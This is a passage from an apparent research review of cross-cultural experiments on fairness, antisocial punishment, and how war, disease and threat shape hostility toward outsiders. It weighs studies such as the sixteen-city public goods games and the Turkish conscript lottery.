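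Villages can still matter a great deal in some places. According to the same reply, a Tsimane' player's village explained 13% of the variation in ultimatum offers and 27% in public goods contributions, so Lamba and Mace's suspicion would have been reasonable there. Henrich and colleagues had themselves reported that village membership was the best predictor of how Tsimane' people played, although they could not say why.

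Societies can also differ widely in their offers for reasons other than markets. In one Ecuadorian village, the Achuar and the Quichua live together and intermarry, and both rank near the bottom for market integration. Yet Achuar proposers offered 43% and Quichua proposers 25%, even though the researchers paired players at random, so both groups faced the same chance of refusal. The Achuar depend much more on cooperation outside the family, which fits the other predictor in the original equation.

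Lamba and Mace also had villagers play a cooperation game with salt. Behavior in the money game varied with players' age and how many people they invited to festivals, while behavior in the salt game varied with how many adult sisters they had and the size of their village. Henrich and colleagues took this as support for their view that norms are specific to a context. They also warned that Lamba and Mace had tried dozens of variables, so some of these correlations may be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a result from one game with one kind of reward may not carry over to another.

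### Mice and leprosy patients

Laboratory researchers can assign people to a market at random, which nobody can do with whole societies. Falk and Szech did this in 2013 with an experiment about killing mice. In one version, each person chose between 10 euros and saving the life of a mouse, and 46% took the money. In the other, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, and if they agreed, the mouse died. Over ten rounds, 72% of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the researchers looked after the ones that people saved.)

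However, the people who chose alone had decided only once, while the bargainers had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested the effects of bargaining and repetition separately. Students in Zurich could either take a share of 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some bargained with a partner over the money, and others decided alone the smallest share for which they would give up the donation. Within each group, some did this once and some did it ten times. The table shows the percentage willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

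| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right reproduces Falk and Szech's result, but repetition produced the gap between them. Bargaining made no difference in a single round, and the five-point difference over ten rounds is not statistically significant.

This is partly because Bartling and colleagues, like Falk and Szech, used the lowest price each person accepted in any of the ten rounds, so accepting 10 francs or less once was enough to be counted as willing. Of the people deciding alone, about 40% named the same price every time, and their answers matched those of people who decided only once. Most of the others would take 10 francs or less in at least one round. When each person's median price is used instead, the share willing to take 10 francs or less is about 57% in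 both ten-round groups, still higher than with a single round. The researchers suggest that some people treat a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another.

This removes the main experimental support for the claim that bargaining itself corrupts people, though Bartling and colleagues do not say that markets are harmless in general. Social norms may also restrain traders. When Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) offered a varied sample of Germans trades with real harmful side effects, most refused, and a significant share of buyers and sellers based their decision on what others did.

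But we can't learn much from these experiments about the effects of growing up with markets. The Zurich students had already spent their lives in a market society, and a few more minutes of bargaining probably added little to that experience. Like the experiments that made students "poor" for a few minutes, these measure a response to the immediate situation. The cross-cultural projects do compare lifelong conditions, but researchers cannot assign people to those conditions.

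### Who counts as a stranger

*Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) came closer to combining the advantages of the two. It tested 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some residents take part in the market economy and others live mainly by subsistence. It compared people within the same village, so differences in climate, remoteness or local government could not explain the results, as they might when comparing the Hadza with people in Missouri.

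The players rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. In some versions, a lower report benefited a fellow villager or an outsider. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) reports that people exposed to markets were honest, while those in the traditional economy cheated. The traditional group cheated less when a fellow villager would bear the cost, but not when an outsider would. Lund University likewise describes the market participants as treating villagers and outsiders more alike.

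This result is harder to explain as a rule about sharing cash, since nobody was dividing a sum. The subsistence villagers did restrain themselves for people they knew, so the difference was partly in how far people's concern extended. The earlier low offers to anonymous partners, such as those of the Machiguenga, could likewise have come from people who are considerate toward those they know.

Two residents of one village can still differ in many ways besides their work. Someone who already felt obliged to be honest with outsiders may have been more willing to take a job dealing with them, or more likely to be hired for one. Comparing people within villages therefore rules out many rival causes, but does not by itself show that market work came before the feeling of obligation.

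The economist Benjamin Enke looked for the same pattern in the past by comparing the folklore of more than 900 pre-industrial societies. Groups with money and trade between communities told more stories about trust and about treating everyone by the same moral rules. The link also appeared when he used closeness to old trade routes to predict which groups had markets, which makes it less likely that the link arose because fair-minded groups chose to trade. But trade routes also bring new religions and rulers, and folklore is more direct evidence of what people talked about than of what they did.

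The evidence that markets are associated with fairer treatment of strangers is stronger than the evidence that markets cause it. An idealization procedure would probably start with a wider circle of concern if it used people raised in market societies rather than subsistence villagers. As with the two versions of Ann, whether more information would close the gap depends on whether the villagers cheat outsiders because they mistakenly suspect them or because they care less about them.

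## Punishment: who gets punished in sixteen cities

In the market games, people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish a stingy player. But the punisher in those games could punish only one player. When players can punish anyone in their group, people in some cities also pay to punish those who gave the most.

For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. The students were similar in age, came from middle-class families and usually did not know each other. They played a public goods game in anonymous groups of four, and each player received 20 tokens per round. Every token put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so each earned 32 tokens if all four gave everything, but a free-rider who gave nothing while the other three gave everything earned 44.

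The researchers ran ten rounds under these rules and ten in which players could also punish. After seeing what the others had given, a player could assign each of them up to ten points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three, so four points cancelled the 12 extra tokens a lone free-rider earned. Players did not learn who had punished them.

Antisocial punishment means paying to reduce the earnings of people who cooperated. The researchers counted a punishment as antisocial if the punished player had given at least as much as the punisher. This definition is slightly too broad because it includes cases where a player who gave nothing punished another who gave nothing.

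### What punishment did to contributions

Students in different cities punished free-riders to a fairly similar extent. In Boston, they spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing someone who had given up to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 punishing someone who had given at least 11 less. Antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who gave at least as much as the punisher, varied far more. Some groups hardly used it, while others punished these people as harshly as free-riders.

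The table lists nine of the cities, from the least antisocial punishment to the most, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

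Contributions fell over the ten rounds in almost every city without punishment, whereas with punishment they rose in about half of the cities and held steady in the rest, but at very different levels. Overall, the option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston when punishment was not possible, but only about half as much as them when it was.

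Across the 16 cities, those with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). One likely reason is that free-riders have little incentive to give more if they expect to be punished for that too. Low contributors did respond less to punishment in cities with more antisocial punishment. Among groups in the same city, members contributed about 1.3 fewer tokens for each extra point in their group's average antisocial punishment.

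Students in the cities with the most antisocial punishment also contributed less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had used it. They seem to have brought different norms or expectations to the experiment, as the diplomats in New York brought their parking habits from home.

### Courts and civic norms

Herrmann and colleagues tested whether two national measures could explain these differences. The first, norms of civic cooperation, is based on how justifiable survey respondents think it is to evade taxes, claim benefits they aren't entitled to, or dodge fares. The second, rule of law, combines indicators of how much people trust and obey their society's rules, including the quality of its courts and police and the likelihood of crime.

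In countries with stronger civic norms, students punished free-riders more and cooperators less. In countries with a stronger rule of law, students also punished cooperators less, but they did not punish free-riders significantly more or less. The researchers suggest that people who trust the courts learn to avoid revenge.

This evidence is weaker than the published significance levels suggest. The statistical model treated each group of four as independent, but all the groups in a city share one national score, so there are at most 16 scores to compare. Some cities also don't fit the pattern. Vollan and Pröpper's comparison in *Self governance under weak rule of law and anti-social punishment* (2010) places Greece, Saudi Arabia and Oman above Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and China for rule of law. Yet students in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat punished cooperators the most, and students in Chengdu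 punished them less than students in Zurich did.

### Punishment outside universities

A free-rider in a public goods game takes money from everyone else, including the punisher. As *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) points out, punishment in this game could therefore be retaliation rather than impartial enforcement of a norm. Third-party punishment games separate the two, because the punisher is a bystander who has lost nothing.

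*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reported how 1,762 adults in 15 populations punished in the second round of the cross-cultural project. In every population, people were more likely to punish lower offers. But only about 28% of bystanders among the Tsimane' and the Hadza would pay to punish someone who gave nothing, compared with over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya.

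Populations that punished more were also more generous. Where the lowest offer that bystanders would leave unpunished was 10 percentage points higher, people gave about 2 to 3 points more in the dictator game. This fits Henrich and colleagues' view that norms of punishment and sharing develop together, though a correlation across so few populations can't establish it.

In six of the 14 non-student populations, responders in the ultimatum game also became more likely to reject an offer as it rose above half of the money. In two of those populations, about half or more of responders would turn down all of it. Like a student who spends a token to punish a cooperator, these responders paid to hurt someone who had been generous, but they gave up far more.

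The Hadza resent bad treatment but mostly stay out of other people's disputes. In *Better to Receive Than to Give*, Marlowe reports that 77% of Hadza responders rejected offers of 10% or less. Only 27% of bystanders, in a sample of just 27, said they would punish someone who gave a third person nothing. Most could not see why they would pay to punish. Some thought they might get money back, and almost all of them refused once Marlowe explained that they wouldn't. When he asked what people do about someone stingy or lazy, the Hadza usually said that people move away.

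Third-party punishment can still be common in small societies. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, coded ethnographic descriptions of 60 mostly nonindustrial societies and found it in about 94% of them. However, they counted punishment by councils and other institutions, which puts less of a burden on an individual than confronting a wrongdoer alone. Societies also differed in whom people punished for. People more often punished on behalf of relatives in societies organized more tightly around kinship, and on behalf of the community in those with more specialized labour and more political integration.

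The form of punishment varies too. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people to rate responses to misbehaviour such as overusing a shared resource or listening to music at a funeral. In almost every country, the worse people thought an act was, the more they approved of an angry remark, gossip or avoiding the offender. But the most approved response was an angry remark in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31. People in richer countries were less accepting of physical confrontation and more accepting of gossip.

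The ratings came from convenience samples and correlated only moderately with how people said they respond in their own lives. The scenarios also described the misbehaviour to every participant, so the ratings provide little evidence about whether people in different places would pick out the same offender.

### Why people punish cooperators

Revenge is one obvious motive for punishing cooperators. In the 16 cities taken together, students who had just been punished spent more on punishing cooperators in the next round. They could not know who had punished them, but they had most reason to suspect high contributors. The effect was at least weakly significant in nine cities.

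Vollan and Pröpper found the same motive among subsistence farmers in the Kavango region of north-eastern Namibia. In their game, five villagers each decided how many units to take from a shared forest. After ten rounds, 60 of the 120 players could also punish each other, and about a third of their 303 punishments targeted people who had taken less than the punisher. In later interviews, players spoke of revenge, or *nkoko*, and one said, "To be punished feels like being hurt, I wanted to retaliate."

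The statistical evidence for revenge in Kavango is weaker than the evidence from interviews. Players who were punished for taking too much were more likely to punish restrained players in the next round, but this link was no longer significant when Vollan and Pröpper compared each player only with their own behavior over time. Some players may simply be more likely both to punish and to be punished.

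Revenge also can't explain antisocial punishment in games where players have nothing yet to avenge. Gächter and Herrmann found spiteful punishment in Russia in a game played only once. In a two-player game where one player could steal from the other, *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (2016) found that players in India were roughly ten times as likely as players in the United States to punish a partner who had not stolen.

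Some people may punish to get ahead. A player who spends one token to reduce a rival's total by three gains two tokens relative to that rival. In the other half of the Kavango groups, an inspector fined players who took too much, and the players could not punish each other. Afterwards, 11% of these players said they had compared their gains with other people's, against 40% of those who could punish each other. Since the researchers assigned the rules at random, the power to punish probably made people more competitive within a single session. Groups with many players who compared gains used more antisocial punishment, although those players themselves used less.

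Distrust of strangers could produce the same behaviour. Antisocial punishment was higher in countries that psychologists class as collectivist, where people deal mainly with a close circle and may see strangers as outsiders. But the Kavango villagers generally knew each other and still punished cooperators, so people don't have to be strangers for this to happen. Trust may matter more than familiarity. Three related players who spoke of love and trust chose not to punish, while a group that knew one member had committed a crime punished heavily. However, these are stories from individual groups, and the researchers collected them a year later.

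The best evidence on weak courts is *The cost of noise* (2022), an experiment that added random error to the effects of punishment in an online public goods game. Players punished more, but much of the increase was antisocial, and cooperation did not improve. This supports the idea that people become more spiteful when sanctions are erratic, although a few rounds of an online game are a poor proxy for growing up with corrupt judges.

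*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) varied the share of cooperators in a two-player game and found more antisocial punishment when more people cooperated. This suggests that antisocial punishment is not common in some places because few people there cooperate. Low contributions in Athens are therefore more likely to be a result of antisocial punishment than its cause. However, none of these experiments can explain why Athens and Boston differ, because the researchers did not assign students to cities.

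### Does punishment leave groups better off?

In Kavango, the villagers took less from the forest when they could punish each other, even though some of the punishment was antisocial. But their average earnings fell from 13.2 to 7.3 units per round, because they spent units to punish others and lost units when they were punished. Under official inspection they earned an average of 12.1 units, but much of its effect on harvests had faded by the last few rounds.

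European groups have done better. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023), 1,008 people at seven laboratories in seven countries chose in each round whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. By the last of 30 rounds, 64% to 97% of players had joined one, depending on the laboratory. Members contributed more than outsiders in all seven laboratories and earned significantly more in five. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against assuming the same result in other cultures.

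Punishment depends on the task as well as the culture. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) confirmed in experiments in southern Europe that antisocial punishment undermined cooperation in the usual game. In a second game, where the smallest contribution determined what everyone received, similar players punished less and the group ended up better off.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, depending on details such as the number of rounds and whether players could talk. Outside the laboratory, Foster, Postma and colleagues (2026), in *Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of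 microfinance repayment*, examined groups of borrowers who are jointly responsible for a loan. Measures related to punishment had the strongest links with repayment, though results varied widely between studies.

### Agreeing to punish and disagreeing about whom

An idealization procedure that corrected factual errors would settle some of these disagreements. A player who punishes a generous stranger because he suspects she punished him may be wrong, and might stop if he knew she hadn't. But the procedure would also tell him who did, and if he wants revenge, he will punish that person instead.

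Other disagreements need not involve any error. Suppose Dana gives all 20 of her tokens and the other three players give 5 each. Dana ends the round with 14 tokens and the others with 29 each. One observer thinks the others exploited Dana and wants to punish them, while another thinks she was showing them up and wants to punish her. They can disagree even if both know every contribution and payoff. Evidence that punishing cooperators makes groups poorer might persuade the second observer, but only if that observer cares more about the group's earnings than about being outdone.

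If unreliable courts make people more vengeful, someone raised under reliable courts would start the procedure with different views about who deserves punishment. A theorist could assume reliable courts for everyone, but that choice of baseline conditions would need its own defence. This need would be easy to overlook, because the students in Boston and Muscat behaved much alike when they only had to decide how much to give. People in nearly all of the 57 countries also agreed that worse conduct deserves a stronger response, as Dana's two observers could.

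## Threat: war, disease and hostility to outsiders

War harms people and gives them an enemy to blame. Several teams of researchers have asked whether it leaves them more hostile to outsiders, more generous to their own side, or both. Biologists have proposed that infectious disease also makes people more hostile to outsiders, because strangers can carry it. The evidence about war is much better, mainly because researchers can compare people who suffered violence with neighbours who did not.

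### Children in Georgia and villagers in Sierra Leone

Bauer, Cassar and colleagues (2014), in *War’s Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases*, ran similar experiments after two wars. In Georgia they tested 543 children aged 3 to 12, six months after the week-long war with Russia in 2008. In Sierra Leone they tested 586 adults, eight years after the end of an eleven-year civil war that had killed more than 50,000 civilians.

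Each player chose between two ways of dividing tokens with an anonymous partner. In the Sharing Game, adults could choose 10 tokens for each player, or 15 for themselves and 5 for the partner. In the Envy Game, they could choose 10 for each player, or 13 for themselves and 16 for the partner. A selfish player takes 15 tokens in the Sharing Game and 13 in the Envy Game. A player who wants equality takes 10 in both, giving up 5 tokens in the first game and 3 in the second. A spiteful player chooses the unequal split in the Sharing Game and the equal one in the Envy Game, to leave the partner with as little as possible. The children chose between similar splits, using tokens that they could exchange for sweets, pencils and small toys.

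The researchers randomly assigned each Georgian child a partner from the child's own classroom or a different Georgian school, and each Sierra Leonean a partner from the player's own village or a distant one. The outsiders were therefore strangers but not wartime enemies. The table gives the percentage of players who chose the equal split with a partner from their own group. It covers Georgian children aged 7 to 12 and Sierra Leoneans who were 7 to 20 during the war.

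| | Least affected by war | Most affected by war |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, Sharing Game | 49% | 68% |
| Georgia, Envy Game | 25% | 58% |
| Sierra Leone, Sharing Game | 32% | 57% |
| Sierra Leone, Envy Game | 16% | 43% |

The most affected Georgian children had experienced the fighting and were still living away from home. In Sierra Leone, the most affected people came from households where the war had killed one member and injured another.

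Exposure to war did not increase sharing with outsiders. Georgian children who had seen nothing of the war shared equally about half the time, whether with a classmate or a stranger. Among the displaced children, only 32% shared equally with a stranger. That drop could be due to chance, but displaced children were also 36 percentage points more likely to share equally with a classmate than with a stranger, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In Sierra Leone, exposure to violence made no clear difference to sharing with people from distant villages.

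The affected children were less selfish toward their classmates, but their choices were not always kinder. The share who were selfish in both games fell from 35% to 8%, and the share who chose equality in both rose from 9% to 34%. But the share who chose spitefully in both also rose, from 16% to 24%. Choosing equality in the Envy Game also leaves both partners with less. One Georgian girl defended this choice by saying "sometimes people fight if one has more and other less".

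The effect depended on age. War made no measurable difference to children aged 3 to 6. Among Sierra Leoneans aged 7 to 20 during the war, the most affected chose equality with fellow villagers more often than the least affected did, by 26 percentage points in the Sharing Game and 31 in the Envy Game. Among those who were older, the differences were 17 and 4 points. Developmental calibration would predict this pattern. However, the upper age limit of 20 comes from Sierra Leone alone, and a limit of 21 fits almost as well. The samples are also small, with only 58 people in the comparison of how the younger Sierra Leoneans treated fellow villagers. The rise in sharing within the group narrowly misses statistical significance in both countries.

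Exposure to violence was closer to random in Georgia than in Sierra Leone. Most of the fighting in Georgia was air strikes, shelling and tank fire, and the Russian soldiers did not know the local families. A child's height, age, sex and family size did not predict whether the child was displaced. In Sierra Leone, rebels and soldiers attacked villagers face to face over many years and could have picked their victims. Large surveys found no sign that the attackers chose people by ethnicity, religion or education, but nobody had measured how generous the villagers were before the war. In both countries the pattern remained when Bauer and colleagues compared only children at the same school or neighbours in the same village.

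### What the pooled studies found

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data from 16 studies of war, including several from Uganda and others from Burundi, Nepal and Israel. People who had experienced more violence scored 7 to 8% of a standard deviation higher on an overall index of cooperation. In economic games, they were about 25% of a standard deviation more prosocial towards their own group. The effect on their treatment of outsiders was 4% of a standard deviation and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though only four estimates covered outsiders. The effects did not fade over the decade or so after a war.

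One of the 16 studies tested young street footballers in Sierra Leone. Players who had experienced more violence gave more to their teammates, but not to their opponents, in a dictator game. They also received more yellow and red cards.

In Tajikistan, where neighbours had fought each other, the results were different. Researchers paired people with an anonymous partner from the same village, who might have been on the other side. Those who had experienced violence trusted this partner less, especially where the opposing sides lived intermixed. But they joined more local groups, where they could choose the other members. Living in the same village evidently isn't enough to make two people members of the same group.

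People may also become more cooperative without an enemy. The 2016 review found that victims of crime were more cooperative, by about as much as victims of war. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* describes research in Burundi in which people who had lived through droughts or violence were more altruistic towards their neighbours. The war studies may therefore have measured a response to insecurity in general.

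These studies compare people within countries that had been at war, so even the least affected had lived through some of it, as FREE Policy Briefs (2025) notes in a summary of later research. Such comparisons miss any change that a war causes equally in everyone. The later research mostly reports that violence reduces trust.

*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025), the largest review, pooled 172 studies from more than 50 countries and found that wartime violence had no reliable effect on altruism, voting or trust in people generally. The estimate for altruism was slightly positive overall but negative, though not significantly so, in the studies whose designs came closest to random assignment. Victims joined more social groups, but this effect was larger when people reported their own exposure than when researchers took it from records, and it was no longer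 significant after a correction for publication bias.

Findings on hostility towards former enemies were more consistent. People who had experienced violence disliked those enemies more, felt more threatened by them, and identified more strongly with their own side. The effects on dislike and perceived threat were as large in the better-designed studies as in the rest. These effects are small for any one person. The simple correlation between exposure to violence and antagonism towards the enemy was 0.11, so exposure accounts for only about 1% of the variation between people.

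Barceló found no consistent increase in hostility to groups that had no part in the war, such as immigrants. This counts against the idea that danger makes people suspicious of outsiders in general. *Wartime Violence, Empathy, and Intergroup Altruism* found that in Liberia, people and communities with more experience of civil war were less biased in their treatment of refugees from Ivory Coast.

Barceló's review does not quite refute the 2016 finding, because the review's measure of altruism combines gifts to one's own group with gifts to anyone else. If violence makes people give more to neighbours and less to outsiders, the two changes could cancel out. To test this, researchers would need to measure the two kinds of gift separately among people sent to war at random.

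### A lottery for Turkish conscripts

Turkey's army in effect ran this experiment. Between 1984 and 2011 it drafted about 14 million men, usually in their early twenties, and assigned them to bases by a public lottery. About a quarter went to the south-east, where the army was fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed separatist group. The lottery took account of a man's branch, occupation and home province, but among men who were alike in these respects, chance decided who went to the conflict zone.

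In 2019, Kibris, Pickard and Uler asked 1,283 veterans in peaceful western provinces how much of 2,500 lira, slightly more than a month's minimum wage, they would give to a family in need (*The impact of armed conflict exposure on altruistic and parochial preferences*, 2026). Some heard that the family lived in Amasya, whose people are nearly all ethnic Turks. The others heard that it lived in Hakkari, which is about 90% Kurdish and lies in the conflict zone. The researchers did not mention ethnicity or the war, and carried out the decisions of two men chosen at random.

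Men who had served outside the conflict zone gave about the same amount to the family in Hakkari as to the family in Amasya. Men who had served in the conflict zone gave 136 lira less to the Hakkari family than other veterans did, compared with an average donation of 1,635 lira. They gave slightly more to the Amasya family, but this difference was not significant. Most of these men had left the army at least a decade earlier.

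Men who had been in combat accounted for the pattern. They gave substantially more to the Turkish family and less to the Kurdish one than other veterans. Men who had served in the conflict zone without fighting treated the two families alike. This difference makes it less likely that the men were only reacting to what they had learned about Hakkari while stationed nearby. But the lottery did not determine which men in the zone saw combat, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one.

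Kibris and colleagues suggest that victims elsewhere became more generous to their own group because war had left whole communities short of food and security, so neighbours needed each other. The Turkish veterans had gone home to places without such needs. On this view, the extra generosity was a behavioural response that would disappear with the shortage. The 2016 review argues against this kind of explanation. Players in anonymous games can't expect anything in return, young children are unlikely to calculate the value of mutual insurance, and an aid programme in Sierra Leone raised incomes without changing how much people cooperated.

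The veterans' ages may reconcile the two views. The typical conscript entered the army between 20 and 22, just after the ages at which war most affected the Sierra Leoneans. If war increases generosity within the group mainly in people who experience it before their twenties, the lottery study would not detect this. So although the Turkish study is good evidence that war can turn grown men against the other side, it is weak evidence about war's effect on children.

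*Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* used a natural experiment among Turkish conscripts to study the effects of war. Men who had experienced armed conflict were hardly more active in social or political life, but they were more opposed to peaceful ways of ending conflicts and more hostile to minorities.

### Four peoples who raid each other

The Turkish conscripts faced the enemy for 15 to 18 months. In northern Kenya, raiding is a normal part of life for the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, four herding peoples who compete for pasture and water and steal each other's livestock. The Turkana also raid the Ik. In one Turkana area, raids cause half of all deaths among adult men.

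Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied whom people in these societies think they should help. They read 16 short stories to members of nine clans. In each story, someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan of the same people, or another people, and each participant heard only one version. Participants said whether the main character had acted rightly.

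The researchers also asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 local norms, on matters from marriage to the conduct of raids. They used the answers to calculate how much two groups differ culturally:

cultural F_ST = variation between the groups ÷ total variation

Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of an equally large group accept a norm, so 60% accept it overall. Each group is 0.2 away from the average, so the variation between them is 0.2² = 0.04. The total variation is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and F_ST is 0.04 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.17. Averaged over the 49 norms, F_ST was at most 0.06 between clans of the same people and 0.09 to 0.22 between pairs of different peoples.

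People were much less willing to endorse helping strangers from culturally distant groups. When cultural distance (F_ST) rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that someone would endorse helping fell by almost half. Differences in norms about raiding best predicted this drop. The drop was smallest when the stranger was a hungry woman who needed relief food or an injured man on his way to hospital, so even people who raid each other recognize some duties to each other.

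Handley and Mathew explain the pattern with cultural group selection, the theory that norms spread when they help the groups that hold them to defeat or outgrow other groups. A norm against stealing from any other Turkana protects nearly a million people and lets them unite against their rivals. The herders know how much they lose by raiding, and their elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, but the norms that permit raids on other peoples have survived. In this report's terms, these are inherited norms.

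The Rendille are an exception. They more often endorsed helping the Samburu than helping Rendille from another clan, even though they are culturally closer to other Rendille. They are few and militarily weak, and they depend on the Samburu's friendship. An alliance can therefore lead people to cooperate with another group even when the two remain culturally distinct.

The study shows where cooperation stops more clearly than it shows why. All four peoples take part in raids, so the researchers could not test whether people who live in peace limit cooperation differently. Participants reported what they thought was right, and they may not always act on it. Cultural difference was also closely correlated with geographic distance (0.93). Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of distance once they accounted for culture, but the effects of two such closely correlated variables are hard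 to separate. Four peoples also provide only six pairs to compare, regardless of how many individuals are surveyed.

### Disease and the avoidance of strangers

This last problem is much worse in research on disease, where most of the evidence comes from comparing countries. In *Parasite-stress promotes in-group assortative sociality* (2012), the biologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill argued that infectious disease makes people loyal to kin and wary of outsiders. Parasites evolve quickly, so strains differ from place to place, and people develop defences against the local ones. A stranger may carry a strain that locals cannot resist, or may ignore local customs that keep people healthy, such as ways of preparing food. Strangers also bring trade, new ideas and marriage partners. These benefits outweigh the risk where disease is rare, but where it is common, people do better to stay close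 to home, marry locally and rely on relatives.

Fincher and Thornhill reported that countries and American states with more infectious disease also have stronger family ties and more religious people. They interpreted religious participation as a sign of commitment to one's own group. Fincher, Thornhill and two colleagues had earlier found a correlation of about −0.7 between a country's past burden of disease and its score for individualism. If people avoid strangers to avoid infection, diseases that pass from person to person should matter more than those people catch only from animals. A 2010 paper tested this prediction across countries and found that they did.

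But disease is also most common in poor, hot countries with weak governments, and any of these conditions might make people depend on their relatives. In *Institutions, Parasites and the Persistence of In-group Preferences* (2013), Daniel Hruschka and Joseph Henrich found that the quality of government predicted favouritism towards one's own group more consistently than disease did. People who can't rely on courts, police or public services have good reason to rely on their families, even where they are unlikely to catch a disease from strangers.

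### Why neighbouring countries are not separate tests

A more basic objection is that a comparison of countries may contain fewer independent observations than it has countries. Francis Galton raised it in 1889, after the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Galton pointed out that some of these societies might have copied their customs from each other or inherited them from a common ancestor, which would make them duplicates of one case.

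Suppose that centuries ago, one people settled four countries in the cool north and another settled four in the hot south. The two peoples had different ideas about family loyalty, which their descendants kept.

| | Disease burden | Family loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Four northern countries | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 30, 34, 30, 34 |
| Four southern countries | 7, 7, 9, 9 | 70, 74, 70, 74 |

Across the eight countries, the correlation between disease and loyalty to family is 0.94, but all of it comes from the difference between the two founding peoples. Among the northern countries alone, those with more disease are no more loyal, and the same is true in the south. If disease has nothing to do with loyalty, there was still an even chance that the people who went south would be the more loyal ones. The probability of getting this pattern by accident is about one half, not the less than one in a thousand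 that a standard test would give.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing countries only within a region, or by using statistical models that account for similarities between countries that are close together or speak related languages. Both methods make a real effect harder to detect. If disease had made all the southern countries more loyal, a comparison within the south would not show the effect. A correlation that disappears under these controls may therefore still reflect a real cause, but it is no longer good evidence for one.

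Thomas Currie and Ruth Mace examined Fincher and Thornhill's data in the same way in *Analyses do not support the parasite-stress theory of human sociality* (2012). They found no evidence of a strong, universal relationship. They added that even a real correlation would not show that people had become loyal to their kin to avoid infection.

The problem extends well beyond one hypothesis. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most-cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for non-independence. Their simulations suggested that the controls researchers most often use are too weak. When they reanalysed twelve published correlations with better controls, half were compatible with no relationship. *How culturally unique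 are pandemic effects?* uses pathogen prevalence and individualism as an example of the kind of comparison in which the problem is most evident.

### Strict norms in 33 nations

*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), by the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues, linked a wider range of threats to what they call tightness, meaning how strong a society's norms are and how little people tolerate those who break them. They surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations, who rated statements about their country, such as that it has many norms people are supposed to follow. Gelfand argued that people who face invasion, disasters, disease or crowding need to coordinate, and that strict norms help them do so. Tightness correlated at 0.77 with population density in 1500, 0.47 with natural disasters, 0.41 with past threats from neighbouring states and 0.36 with past disease.

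Galton's objection applies here too. The five tightest nations were all in Asia, and the three loosest (Ukraine, Estonia and Hungary) had all lived under communist governments until around 1990. With 33 independent nations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant, and all four correlations here do. But if shared history leaves the equivalent of only 12 independent cases, the threshold would rise to about 0.58, and only the correlation with population density would exceed it. The figure of 12 is a guess, but it shows how little similarity between neighbours would undermine the other three.

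Density is also the least obvious threat of the four, because people who live close together may need strict rules about noise, water and waste without being in any danger. Even if danger does make norms stricter, we would need more evidence to show that it makes people hostile to outsiders. Someone who disapproves of loud talking in a library may treat citizens and foreigners alike.

### Which claims have the best support

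The best-supported claim is that people who experience violence become more hostile to the group they blame for it. Studies from dozens of countries support this, a lottery-based study found the same result, and the effect lasts for many years. There is nearly as much evidence that violence strengthens people's attachment to their own side. It is less certain that they become more generous to their own side, because the pooled studies have conflicting results and the Turkish veterans as a whole showed no significant increase. The claim that late childhood and adolescence are a sensitive period is plausible, but the evidence comes from only a few hundred people in two countries.

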